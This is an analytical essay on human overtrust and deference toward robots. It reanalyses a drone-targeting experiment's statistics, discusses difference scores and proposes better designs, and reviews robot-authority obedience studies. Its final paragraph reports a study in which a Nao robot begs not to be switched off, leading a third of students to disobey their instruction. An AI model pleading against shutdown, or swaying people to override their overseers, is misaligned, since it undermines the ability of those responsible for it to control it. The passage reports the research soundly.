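| First decisions kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions that followed the robot when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

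Participants almost never changed a decision when the robot agreed, so the reversals were not just people reconsidering on their own. The 67.3% is the share of disagreements that ended in a reversal, although UC Merced's announcement reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. Some participants may have reversed their decisions nearly every time the robot disagreed, and others hardly ever.

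The loss of accuracy also applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Participants kept nearly all their decisions in the other half, so their accuracy over all 12 trials fell by about 9 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 12 in Experiment 2.

Participants in Experiment 1 were selective about which decisions they reversed. If they had reversed a random 58.3% of their decisions, only 46.3% would have been correct afterwards, but 53.8% were. Participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse a correct decision than an incorrect one, so they seem to have had some sense of when they were right.

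The accuracy figure for Experiment 2 is hard to reconcile with this. Random reversals would have left 44.8% of decisions correct, and selective ones should have left more, but Holbrook and colleagues report 41.3%. The figures are consistent only if participants' first decisions were right at least 75% of the time in the trials where the robot disagreed, well above their average of 65.0%. Nothing in the design would produce such a difference, so the reversal rate for Experiment 2 is more reliable than the drop in accuracy.

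Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people took the simulation seriously and were reluctant to kill. The same reluctance may explain why participants in Experiment 1 went along with the robot slightly more often when deciding whether to fire than when identifying targets. A participant who still thought a photograph had shown an enemy could withdraw because the robot's doubts made the risk of a mistake seem too great.

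### A body and a human manner made little difference

Holbrook and colleagues expected a robot in the room to be more persuasive than one on a screen. They found no such effect on identifications or firing decisions (p = 0.860 and 0.996), although participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86).

In Experiment 2, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the silent one. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a modest effect of humanlike interaction, because both talking robots differed significantly from the silent one in a test that compared responses to disagreement with responses to agreement. The reversal rates alone are less convincing, because each group faced between 800 and 900 disagreements, and the gap of 2.8 percentage points between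 the humanoid and the silent machine could easily arise by chance in samples of that size.

The silent robot never thanked participants for changing their minds or objected when they didn't, yet they still gave way to it in almost two-thirds of disagreements. Politeness towards a talkative robot can therefore explain only a small part of the reversals. The comparison cannot show how many were due to deference to authority, because all three robots had the same role.

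### Ratings of the robot's intelligence

After the last trial, participants rated the robot on the Godspeed questionnaires, including the five word pairs for perceived intelligence. Holbrook and colleagues collected these ratings to find out how much reversals came from trust in the robot's competence and how much from other motives, such as deference to authority. They predicted moderation, meaning that the size of one effect depends on a second variable. Here, they expected the robot's disagreement to have a larger effect on people who thought the robot was more intelligent.

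The prediction held for identifications in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.018) and for firing decisions. When Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, they again found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their identifications more often. But the coefficients they give for this relationship are negative (−0.55 in Experiment 1 and −0.63 in Experiment 2), which would normally mean that these participants reversed less often.

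The main text does not explain the signs, but its other figures suggest an explanation. In its notes, a reversal is coded as 1 and a repeated decision as 0, while the robot's disagreement is coded as 1 and its agreement as 0. With that coding, the model for Experiment 1 implies that participants reversed about 99% of their decisions when the robot disagreed and about a third when it agreed, but the reported rates were 58.3% and 1.2%.

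The figures make sense if the model instead predicts *keeping* the first decision and treats disagreement as its starting point. The coefficients for the other variables then also run the opposite way from the notes. Assuming that half of the first decisions were "ally", the log odds of keeping a decision after a disagreement are the model's baseline plus average adjustments for the robot's form, the choice of "ally" and a correct first decision:

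−1.33 + (0.51 × 0.22) + (0.50 × 0.49) + (0.72 × 0.83) ≈ −0.38

This corresponds to keeping 41% of decisions and reversing 59%, very close to the reported reversal rate of 58.3%. The same reading gives about the right rate when the robot agreed, and it matches the finding that participants were more likely to keep correct decisions and decisions that a target was an ally. The negative coefficients therefore almost certainly mean that people who thought the robot was intelligent were less likely to keep their own answer, as the text reports.

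The coefficients refer to standard deviations of the intelligence rating, each of which is about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. A rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 1.7 in Experiment 1 and 1.9 in Experiment 2. Applied to the average reversal rates, this gives roughly the following:

| Rating of the robot's intelligence | Reversals, Experiment 1 | Reversals, Experiment 2 |
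|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 45% | 52% |
| Average | 58% | 67% |
| One standard deviation above average | 71% | 79% |

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were clearly more likely to follow it, but those who gave it below-average ratings still followed it about half the time. Most of them probably did not think it was stupid, because the average rating was about 4 and a rating one standard deviation lower was still above the middle of the scale.

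### What happened to participants' confidence

Participants were unsure of their first decisions, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100 in Experiment 1 and 56 in Experiment 2. When the robot disagreed, those who kept their decision had an initial confidence of about 66 or 67, compared with about 49 or 50 for those who reversed it. As in the studies of AI advice by Takayanagi and colleagues, people were more likely to reverse their decision when they were less sure of it.

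The table shows how confidence changed between the first and second decisions, and whether the change was related to how intelligent the participant thought the robot was.

| What happened | Change, Experiment 1 | Change, Experiment 2 | Among those who rated the robot more intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot agreed, decision kept | +16 | +16 | Larger rise in both experiments |
| Robot disagreed, decision kept | −9 | −8 | Larger fall in Experiment 1 only |
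| Robot disagreed, decision reversed | 0 | +4 | Larger rise in Experiment 2 only |

People who trust the robot's competence should feel encouraged when it agrees with them, troubled when it disagrees, and more confident after adopting its answer. Only encouragement from agreement was related to the robot's perceived intelligence in both experiments. In Experiment 1, participants who reversed their decisions were no more confident afterwards, and Holbrook and colleagues conclude that they gave way while still unsure whether the robot was right. In Experiment 2, confidence rose slightly after reversals, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust in the robot's competence at the task.

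This rise in confidence was larger among participants who gave way to the silent machine (6.75 points) than among those who gave way to the humanoid (2.58 points). Holbrook and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Perhaps a few people gave way to the humanoid because of its reactions without being persuaded by it, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

### Rating oneself and the robot on the same task

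Because the Godspeed questions cover neither a particular task nor the participant's own ability, Holbrook and colleagues added a comparative ability rating to Experiment 2, which measures how able a person thinks the machine is at a task compared with themselves. After the final trial, participants rated how capable the robot and they themselves were of identifying the targets correctly. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

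terrible – bad – fair – good – perfect

On average, participants rated the robot 3.78, close to "good", and themselves 2.85, a little below "fair". But their first decisions were right 65.0% of the time, while the robot was right only half the time.

The more capable a participant thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more often they reversed both their identifications and their firing decisions when it disagreed. These participants also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them or when they switched to its answer, and less confident when they kept their own answer despite its disagreement. The general intelligence ratings showed much the same pattern. The main text doesn't give how strong these relationships were or how the two ratings were combined, such as by subtracting one from the other, so it is unclear whether the comparison predicted reversals better than perceived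 intelligence did.

Given the average ratings, it makes sense that participants often switched to the robot's answer. Someone who thinks the robot is better, and who is equally unsure about every photograph, should switch whenever the two disagree. Participants switched in about two-thirds of disagreements, and they were more confident in the decisions they kept. They may have thought the robot was better overall but trusted their own memory of particular photographs.

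### What Holbrook and colleagues concluded

After Experiment 1, Holbrook and colleagues concluded that participants changed their minds "at least in part" because they saw the robot as competent. They contrasted this with motives to conform that are unrelated to competence, such as deference to the robot as an authority. After Experiment 2, they concluded that participants seemed to have acted out of trust in the robots' intelligence and competence at the task, "rather than (or in addition to) other possible motives to conform."

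The words in brackets change the claim considerably. "Rather than" means that competence replaces deference as the explanation, while "in addition to" allows that the same participants may also have been deferring. The ratings fit the conclusion that belief in the robot's competence was one reason for the reversals. They are weaker evidence that it explains the reversals instead of deference, because a person can believe that a robot is competent and also feel obliged to obey it.

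In describing their methods, Holbrook and colleagues say they included the comparative rating to confirm that participants had reversed their decisions because of misplaced trust in the robot's competence. Elsewhere they write that people were disposed to "overtrust and defer to unreliable AI", but they seem to mean "defer" in the everyday sense of giving way, which does not imply that the robot had authority.

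In *How I AI*, a later UC Merced interview about his laboratory's work on emergencies, Holbrook says his team wants to understand when people stop feeling personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". This loss of responsibility is close to Milgram's agentic state, and someone in that state might follow a robot without rating it above themselves.

### Why competence-based trust was still overtrust

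The robot was right only half the time, whatever participants believed about it, because it agreed with their first decisions in exactly half the trials. If a participant's first decisions were right 65% of the time, the robot was right in 65% of the trials where it agreed and 35% of those where it disagreed, which averages to 50%. The average is the same for any level of skill.

The robot's advice was even worse than that when it disagreed with the participant. It was then right only if the participant was wrong, which was about 28% of the time in Experiment 1 and 35% in Experiment 2. A participant who knew this would have ignored the robot. Relying on it was therefore overtrust, even for someone who followed it only because they thought it was good at the task.

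Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty, since it admitted it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreements were weak evidence that it was faulty. Someone who thought they were only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them in half the trials. A participant who was right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90% of the time in about four of the 12 trials, and the robot in the experiment disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference without being told any of the right answers.

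Participants also had some reason to expect the robot to do well, so trusting it was not foolish, even though it was a mistake. The robot had told them that it could process such images, and people expect a computer to easily remember which of eight photographs had a tick. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that even the silent machine may have seemed well suited to classifying images.

This kind of mistake fits the definition of overtrust that some of the same researchers use in their work on evacuations. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, defines overtrust as underestimating either the harm that could come from following a robot or the chance that its recommendation is wrong. By that definition, someone who obeyed a robot they thought was probably wrong would be overtrusting it only if they underestimated the harm.

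## Whether ability ratings can rule out deference to authority

In the drone experiment, participants who rated the robot further above themselves gave way to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people were trusting its competence. As an argument against deference, it needs two premises:

1. If people gave way only out of deference, how often they did so would not vary with how able they thought the robot was compared with themselves.
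2. How often they gave way did vary with this.
3. So deference was not the only reason they gave way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only the possibility that people followed the robot entirely out of deference. Concluding that nobody deferred requires the further assumption that people who believe in a robot's competence never also defer to it. That isn't true of human superiors. A nurse may think a consultant knows more medicine than she does and also feel bound to do as he says.

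### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an experimenter sorts participants into three groups by how they rated the robot's ability and counts how often each group reverses a decision when the robot disagrees. The figures in the table are invented.

| Why people reverse | Rate the robot better | Rate it equal | Rate it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Deference only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
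| Both | 90% | 75% | 60% |

If only competence matters, people who rate the robot worse than themselves still reverse 20% of the time, because they aren't equally sure of every answer. The bottom row assumes that either motive is enough for a reversal and that the two are independent. People who rate the robot worse then keep their decision only when neither motive makes them reverse it, which happens 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

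Reversals rise with the ratings in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle one. Such a rise therefore rules out deference as the only motive, but it doesn't distinguish belief in competence alone from belief in competence combined with deference.

The same is true if different people have different motives. If half of the participants only defer and the other half only judge competence, the three groups reverse 65%, 50% and 35% of the time. If four in five only defer, the figures are 56%, 50% and 44%. A large enough experiment would still find a statistically significant link between ratings and reversals, because a significant result is only evidence that the link isn't zero.

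### People who think themselves better and still give way

Adding deference to belief in the robot's competence makes the most difference among people who rate the robot worse than themselves. Their reversals rise from 20% to 60%, while reversals among people who rate the robot better rise only from 80% to 90%. An experimenter looking for deference should therefore start with people who think they are better than the robot but give way to it anyway.

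Probably few participants in the drone experiment rated themselves above the robot. Based on the averages and spreads that Holbrook and colleagues report, about 11% of participants (47 of 423) would have done so if their ratings of themselves and the robot were unrelated and roughly bell-shaped. If the ratings were moderately correlated, the number could be anywhere from about 30 to 60. Each of these people faced six disagreements with the robot, which is enough for a rough estimate, and the data are in a public archive.

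However, a high reversal rate in this group would not prove deference. A person who is better than the robot overall may still have good reason to follow it when she is guessing, like the customer who knew about brick but not plasterboard. People also give way to machines that have no authority. Even confident people did so in 16% of disagreements with the AI that Takayanagi and colleagues had labelled 51% accurate, and in 35.9% of disagreements in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

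Participants who rated themselves above the drone robot might therefore have reversed 35% of their decisions without deferring to its authority. The experimenter could look only at disagreements in which these participants were also sure of their first answer. She would still need to know how often similar people give way to a robot without authority, and whether politeness or some other motive could explain the reversals beyond that rate.

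### Ratings that came after the decisions

Participants in the drone experiment rated the robot's ability and their own after the last trial, when they had already chosen whether to change their decisions. Someone who had reversed five decisions might have explained this to herself by concluding that the robot was good at the task, while someone who had reversed none might have concluded that it wasn't very good.

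This could produce the whole pattern without any competence-based trust. Suppose 300 people each disagree with the robot once. Beforehand, 100 rate the robot better than themselves, 100 equal and 100 worse. Half of each group reverse their decision, purely out of deference. Afterwards, three in five of those who reversed raise their rating of the robot and three in five of those who did not reverse lower theirs, in each case by one step if the scale allows it.

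| Rating given afterwards | Reversed | Stood firm | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot better | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Robot worse | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Belief in the robot's competence alone would produce exactly these rates. The adjustment also removes many people from the most informative group, those who thought they were better than the robot but followed it anyway, because they no longer say they are better.

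Self-ratings can shift for a similar reason. A participant who reversed all six times the robot disagreed, and who assumes her final answers were right, must think half of her 12 first answers were wrong. A participant who never reversed can think all 12 were right. The two may rate their own ability differently because of how often they reversed, regardless of why they did or didn't.

Experiments on other tasks give some reason to worry that following advice raises people's ratings of the adviser. Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave some people an AI's advice on planning an event. Afterwards, those people had about a quarter of a standard deviation more confidence in the AI than people who had planned alone. Among those who received advice, the ones who copied more of it had more confidence in the AI afterwards. But only the advice was randomly assigned, and people chose how much of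 it to copy. The effect also seems not to have carried over to the next event, which people planned without advice. In the drone experiment, everyone heard the robot disagree six times, so exposure to advice cannot explain why their ratings differed.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) examines whether people's own success affects how they rate a robot. It reanalyses two experiments in which a simulated robot entered buildings first and recommended whether the participant should put on protective gear before going in. The researchers had fixed the sequence of good and bad advice in advance, so people who worked with the same version of the robot got different results only because they chose differently when to follow its advice.

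In the second experiment, 159 people searched 45 buildings. Those who made more correct choices later rated the robot as more able, even after allowing for how often they had followed it. Each extra correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.07 points higher on a seven-point scale. The evidence is weak, because adding participants' choices to the statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions of the ability ratings (p = 0.079). The first experiment showed no such effect on ability, although only 78 people completed that part of the questionnaire. In both experiments the effect on ratings of the robot's benevolence was clearer, although the robot had not treated the people who did well any more kindly.

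People in the drone experiment never learned whether they had chosen correctly, so success could not have affected their ratings, but how smoothly the exercise went might have. The talking robots thanked some participants for changing their minds and repeated their objections to those who didn't, so people who gave way had a more agreeable partner. If this affected the ratings, they should be more closely linked to reversals with the talking robots than with the silent machine.

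One of Gurney and colleagues' results counts against the idea that people rate a robot highly to justify having followed it. In the second experiment, among people who made the same number of correct choices, those who followed the robot more gave its ability lower ratings. This is not strong evidence, because people who follow a mostly reliable robot also tend to choose correctly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of following the robot from the effect of choosing correctly.

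The drone experiment offers a better defence. Participants were less confident in the first answers they later reversed, and they gave those ratings before reversing, so they could not have lowered them to justify the change. But the ratings measure only how sure participants were of themselves, and an unsure person may be more willing to defer as well as easier to persuade.

Other studies also provide evidence that beliefs about competence affect whether people follow machines. Confident people switched almost twice as often when Takayanagi and colleagues labelled their AI 80% accurate instead of 51%. The label was randomly assigned, so participants could not have made it up afterwards to justify their choices. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) recruited over 1,100 people for *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* and found that their beliefs about how well humans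 and AI perform a task affected whether they heeded advice at all. Beliefs about competence therefore probably mattered in the drone experiment too, although ratings taken afterwards are poor proof of it.

### Other causes of both the ratings and the reversals

Even if the ratings accurately describe what people believed before the task, those beliefs may not be why they followed the robot's recommendations. Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, uses an imaginary training programme for town officials to explain the general problem. The programme works better in towns that have more officials per resident. The government can use this finding to decide where to run the programme, but not to conclude that hiring more officials would make it work better, because those towns may differ from the others in many other ways.

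In the drone experiment, the robot's disagreement corresponds to the training programme, and people's ratings correspond to the number of officials. Disagreement had a larger effect on people with a higher opinion of the robot. We can attribute this to their opinion only if we assume that they did not also differ from the others in something else that made them give way.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice becomes more persuasive because people gain confidence in it. People who rated their confidence in the AI's recommendations higher accepted them much more often, but withholding advice did not significantly change those ratings. The paper therefore treats confidence as a general predictor of acceptance, not as the explanation for the effect of withholding advice.

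Some participants may have felt that the robot was in charge, and for that reason both followed it and assumed it was good at the task. If they followed it because of that assumption, they trusted its competence, even though their belief came from its authority. But if they would have followed it anyway, the belief was a by-product of deference, and the premise that deference doesn't vary with ability ratings is false. Holbrook and colleagues could have tested for this by asking participants how obliged they felt to follow the robot. They measured belief in its competence but not this sense of obligation, so they could find support for the competence explanation but had no direct way to detect deference.

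A favourable general impression of the robot might also raise all its ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. People who rated the drone robot as intelligent also tended to rate it as likeable, lifelike and safe. Perhaps they gave way to it because they liked it. Comparing participants' ratings of the robot with their ratings of themselves does not remove this problem, because liking the robot raises only the robot's rating.

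Holbrook and colleagues found that the five sets of ratings were distinct enough to treat as separate qualities, although the scores for seeming human and seeming alive overlapped heavily. The ratings therefore reflect more than a single overall impression. A stricter test would use ratings of intelligence and likeability together to predict reversals. This would show whether intelligence still mattered among people who liked the robot equally. Even a halo effect is compatible with trust based on competence if people first inferred from the robot's charm that it was capable, as some students did with the robotic dog.

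Participants' ratings of their own ability have a similar weakness. Timid people may rate themselves low at most things and give way to most people, so they would seem to be comparing their ability with the robot's when they are only deferring out of habit. Doubt about the task itself is different, because a participant who knows that she has a poor memory for photographs has a good reason to follow a robot that she thinks has a better one.

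Timidity cannot easily explain the first experiment, in which participants' ratings of the robot alone predicted reversals. But people who think little of themselves might think highly of everyone else, including robots. An experimenter could check this by also asking participants to rate their ability at something unrelated to the task, such as mental arithmetic. If that rating predicted reversals just as accurately as their rating of their ability at the task, timidity would be the better explanation.

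### Why subtracting one rating from the other misleads

The simplest way to compare a participant's two ratings is to subtract their rating of their own ability from their rating of the robot's. The management researcher Jeffrey Edwards has long argued against such difference scores. His *Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001) gives an example from research on job satisfaction. Many studies had found that employees were more satisfied when their experience of a job exceeded their expectations. When other researchers analysed the two separately, they found that satisfaction depended on experience, whatever people had expected.

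The same mistake is easy to make with robots. Suppose reversals correlate at 0.40 with people's ratings of the robot and not at all with their ratings of themselves. If the two ratings are unrelated and vary equally, the difference between them will still correlate with reversals at 0.28. The experimenter might then report that people compare themselves with the robot, even though their self-ratings made no difference.

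A difference score is also often less reliable than the ratings it comes from. A reliability of 0.70 means that 70% of the variation in a rating reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. If both ratings have this reliability, vary equally and correlate at 0.40, their difference has a reliability of:

(0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

Subtracting one rating from the other also discards information. A participant who rates both herself and the robot "terrible" scores zero, as does one who rates both "good".

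Asking people directly how much better or worse the robot is than they are does not solve the problem, because they then have to do the subtraction themselves and don't seem to do it consistently. Edwards reanalysed data on 13 aspects of people's jobs, in which they had rated what they had, what they wanted and the gap between them. Typically, the first two ratings accounted for only 28% of the variation in the reported gap. Sorting people into "better", "equal" and "worse" groups helps illustrate predictions but reduces the analysis's statistical power. With three equal groups, the loss is equivalent to discarding about 28% of the participants.

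Edwards' alternative is to enter both ratings in the same model and let each have its own effect. For reversals, the simplest version is:

log odds of a reversal = a + b × (robot's rating) + c × (own rating)

A difference score forces c to equal −b. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, recommends testing whether this is true instead of assuming it. Three very different results could all produce a significant difference score:

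| Effect of robot's rating (b) | Effect of own rating (c) | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Equally large but negative | People compare the two abilities |
| Positive | None | Only their opinion of the robot matters, or they like it |
| None | Negative | Only self-doubt matters, or they are timid |

Colombatto and colleagues' first study used people's confidence in themselves and in the AI, rated before each task, to predict who would ask for the AI's advice. The coefficients, per standard deviation, were 1.64 for confidence in the AI and −1.68 for confidence in oneself. They are almost equal and opposite, as they should be if people compare the two. Because people gave these ratings first, they could not have been justifying a request they had already made. However, asking for advice is not the same as deferring to it, and the AI had no authority to defer to.

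Separate ratings would help with the drone experiment, but they would not show whether people made a comparison before giving way. If people instead adjusted both ratings afterwards, b would still be positive and c negative.

### A robot that disclaimed authority

The drone robot told participants that the final decisions were theirs, which weakened any authority it had. It also admitted that it could make mistakes, which gave them a reason to trust its competence less.

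The robot's lack of rank is in some ways better evidence against deference than the ratings are. It had no power to punish anyone, it was a partner rather than a commander, and it had told participants that they were in charge. Anyone who thinks most of them were deferring has to explain where the authority came from. It may have come from the university researchers who supplied the robot or from the military setting, but a simpler explanation is that participants believed a machine remembers pictures well.

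But this also limits what the experiment can show about deference in general. A researcher would learn little about whether people obey the police by sending out plainclothes officers to tell passers-by that the choice was theirs. Even if few participants deferred to the drone robot, people might still defer to a robot fire warden or a robot warehouse supervisor.

### An experiment that could separate the two

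A better experiment would vary the robot's skill and its role independently. Participants would first practise the task and learn how often they were right. They would then watch the robot identify 20 pictures, and the experimenter would choose at random whether it got 18 or 11 right. The experimenter would then toss a coin in front of each participant to decide whether the robot would be the mission's commander or an adviser with no rank. Participants would see that chance decided the role, so they would have no reason to think a robot commander was more skilled than a robot adviser.

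Participants should rate themselves and the robot on the task after the coin toss but before the first trial. The experimenter could then check that the robot's role had not changed how able people thought it was. But giving these ratings early could itself affect how participants respond to the robot. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a survey experiment in Kenya, which tested whether people who felt insecure about their land responded more to a politician's speech about land. Asking about land first might change how people heard the speech, but asking afterwards might let the speech change their answers.

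Asking people to compare abilities might make them think about ability when they would otherwise have just gone along with the robot, which would make competence look more important than it normally is. Blackwell and colleagues analyse the Kenyan study's solution, which is to choose at random whether each person answers the questions beforehand or afterwards. They cite two studies of political surveys in which the timing made little difference, but warn against assuming this is true everywhere. In the robot experiment, random timing would also help to reveal self-justification. If ratings predicted reversals much better when people gave them afterwards, many people had probably adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done.

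The next table gives invented reversal rates for the four versions of the robot. As before, "both" means that either motive is enough by itself.

| Robot | Competence only | Deference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record, adviser | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Poor record, commander | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Good record, adviser | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Good record, commander | 80% | 50% | 90% |

This design can detect deference even when competence also matters, because the experimenter compares robots that have the same record but different roles. The comparison is most informative among people who rated their own ability above the robot's beforehand. If they follow a commander's recommendations more often than those of an adviser with the same record, and think the two robots are equally able, belief in the robot's competence cannot explain the difference.

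The robot with the poor record is essential because most people would follow a robot they admire whether or not it had authority. Suppose authority would sway one in eight of the people who would not otherwise reverse their decision. Putting the poor robot in command would raise reversals from 20% to 30%, and an experimenter would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Putting the good robot in command would raise reversals only from 80% to 82.5%, and the same chance of detecting the rise would require about 3,800 people in each group. Participants in the drone experiment rated their robot close to "good", so even if some of them had been ready to defer to authority, most would have had another reason to give way.

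## Experiments in which a robot is given authority

The drone robot was only an adviser, but other researchers have put robots in charge or varied the robots' rank. People who obey such a robot might still do so because they believe it is competent, since they may assume that whoever is in charge knows best.

### Renaming files for a small robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba adapted Milgram's procedure, using a dull task instead of a cruel one. Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand. The researchers said the files would provide data for a machine-learning system, which needed as many examples as possible. They also told participants three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

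For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. When a participant tried to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue," and began again with the first prod at the next attempt. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers report that 86% of participants with the human experimenter obeyed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot.

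Belief in the robot's competence explains little of why participants kept renaming files. The robot may have had information that the system needed more data, but the researchers had already told participants that the amount was up to them. Renaming files also requires no skill at which a robot could be better than a person. Some participants said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken, but they had still carried on.

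Some of this obedience may not have been deference. Participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, as people do when they find it awkward to refuse. The researchers had also said they were helping the engineering department test a robot "highly advanced in artificial intelligence and speech recognition", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, so some people may have stayed to give it a fair test. Every participant had an experimenter urging them on, so the results don't show how many would have continued without one. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), an earlier report on the experiment, limits its conclusion about the difference between human and robot to "our particular robot".

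Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland used a similar task with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the shell-game videos. If a participant seemed reluctant, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds, Pepper or a human experimenter encouraged them to continue. Their university, SWPS, reported in 2025 that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. The gap is much smaller than in Manitoba, but pausing for ten seconds is a weaker sign of wanting to stop than saying so, and the two experiments used different robots.

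Participants supervised by Pepper renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human. They also took an average of 82 seconds per file instead of 23. A few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the 82-second average, since renaming 224 files at that pace would take about five hours. People who obey only out of obligation have little reason to work quickly, so the lower output fits reluctant obedience better than trust in the robot's judgement. Participants may also have found the robot distracting.

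### The researchers behind the robot

Cormier and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been obeying the researchers instead of the robot. In a passage quoted by IEEE Spectrum, they write of "a deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that when the session ended and the robot announced that it would tell the lead researcher, several participants seemed anxious or ashamed. One begged the robot not to tell the researcher, apologised, and added, "I didn't want to stop the research."

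That participant seems to have cared about the researcher's opinion, or about the research itself, as Haslam and Reicher would expect. Yet 76% of participants regarded the robot as a legitimate authority, and they found it hard to explain why. Both findings can be true because people can treat authority that comes from the researcher or the research as the robot's own.

If people obey the human behind a robot, it might matter whether they think a human is controlling it. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) continued the Manitoba research with experiments that included a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying that they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed.

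Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, tested the same idea in a house set up for research. They told 16 people that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a human was controlling it, and they showed the second group the control room. A human controlled it in both cases. Participants imagined that they were checking on a friend's home, where Pepper asked to see their identification. Thirteen of the 16 who thought the robot was autonomous showed it, as did 12 of the 17 who knew about the operator. The two groups' behaviour did not differ significantly in this task or any other, but with groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

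Neither experiment shows whose authority people were obeying. Telling participants that a robot is autonomous changes who they think is choosing its words, but people in both groups still knew that a university had arranged the encounter. A researcher could instead tell some participants that she has put the robot in charge of the session, and others that it belongs to another laboratory and has no part in her study. If the robot then asked all of them to keep renaming files, any authority it got from her should affect only the first group.

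Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. But if participants rated its authority afterwards, those ratings would have the same weakness as the ability ratings in the drone experiment.

### A coach that asks for more practice

Unlike the Manitoba experimenter, a coach might be able to tell whether a participant is ready to stop practising. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave people the difficult task of finding hostile vehicles in blurred radar images. A coach announced how many they had found in each image. Participants were to practise until they felt ready for a test, then press a button to start it.

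There was no test. The first four times a participant pressed the button, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the fifth press ended the session. The researchers measured the time between the first press and the fifth. They ran the experiment with 60 civilians and then with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, whose training emphasises following orders.

| Coach | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
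|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | Not used | 7.8 minutes |

People practised more than twice as long for the human as for any of the robots, with no significant differences between the robots. The cadets practised about as long for the robots as the civilians did. This is only weak evidence that military training doesn't make people defer more to robots, because the coach had no military rank and the researchers did not test the difference between the two samples.

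Belief in the coach's competence could explain some of the extra practice. In the second prompt, the coach told participants that their performance could be improved, which gave anyone who trusted its judgement a reason to go on. In the fourth, it told them that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The coach's judgement was then a reason to stop, so anyone who kept practising had some other motive. The time people spent practising after each prompt would help separate the two explanations, but the averages combine all four prompts.

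Several participants complained that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them. Haring and colleagues think this may have undermined belief in the robots' expertise and so weakened their authority, while ordinary social norms kept the human coach's authority from weakening in the same way. If they are right, the robots' authority depended partly on their apparent competence. But the researchers did not measure how much expertise people thought the coaches had, so the gap between human and robot could reflect belief in the coaches' competence or deference to their authority.

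The experiments also had no group that practised without a coach. Some people might have resumed practising for a while even if only a plain message on the screen had told them to. On the other hand, the researchers excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour. Those people had probably practised longer than most, so the averages for the first experiment may be too low.

Participants who kept going for a robot found the vehicles as accurately as those who kept going for the human, whereas the participants in Poland renamed files slowly. The participants who looked for vehicles expected to take a test, so they had their own reason to work properly.

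### A request from a robot with no authority

Some of this obedience may not depend on authority. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, had 106 students do a short task with a Nao robot and told them beforehand to switch it off at the end. When they were about to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) left it on.

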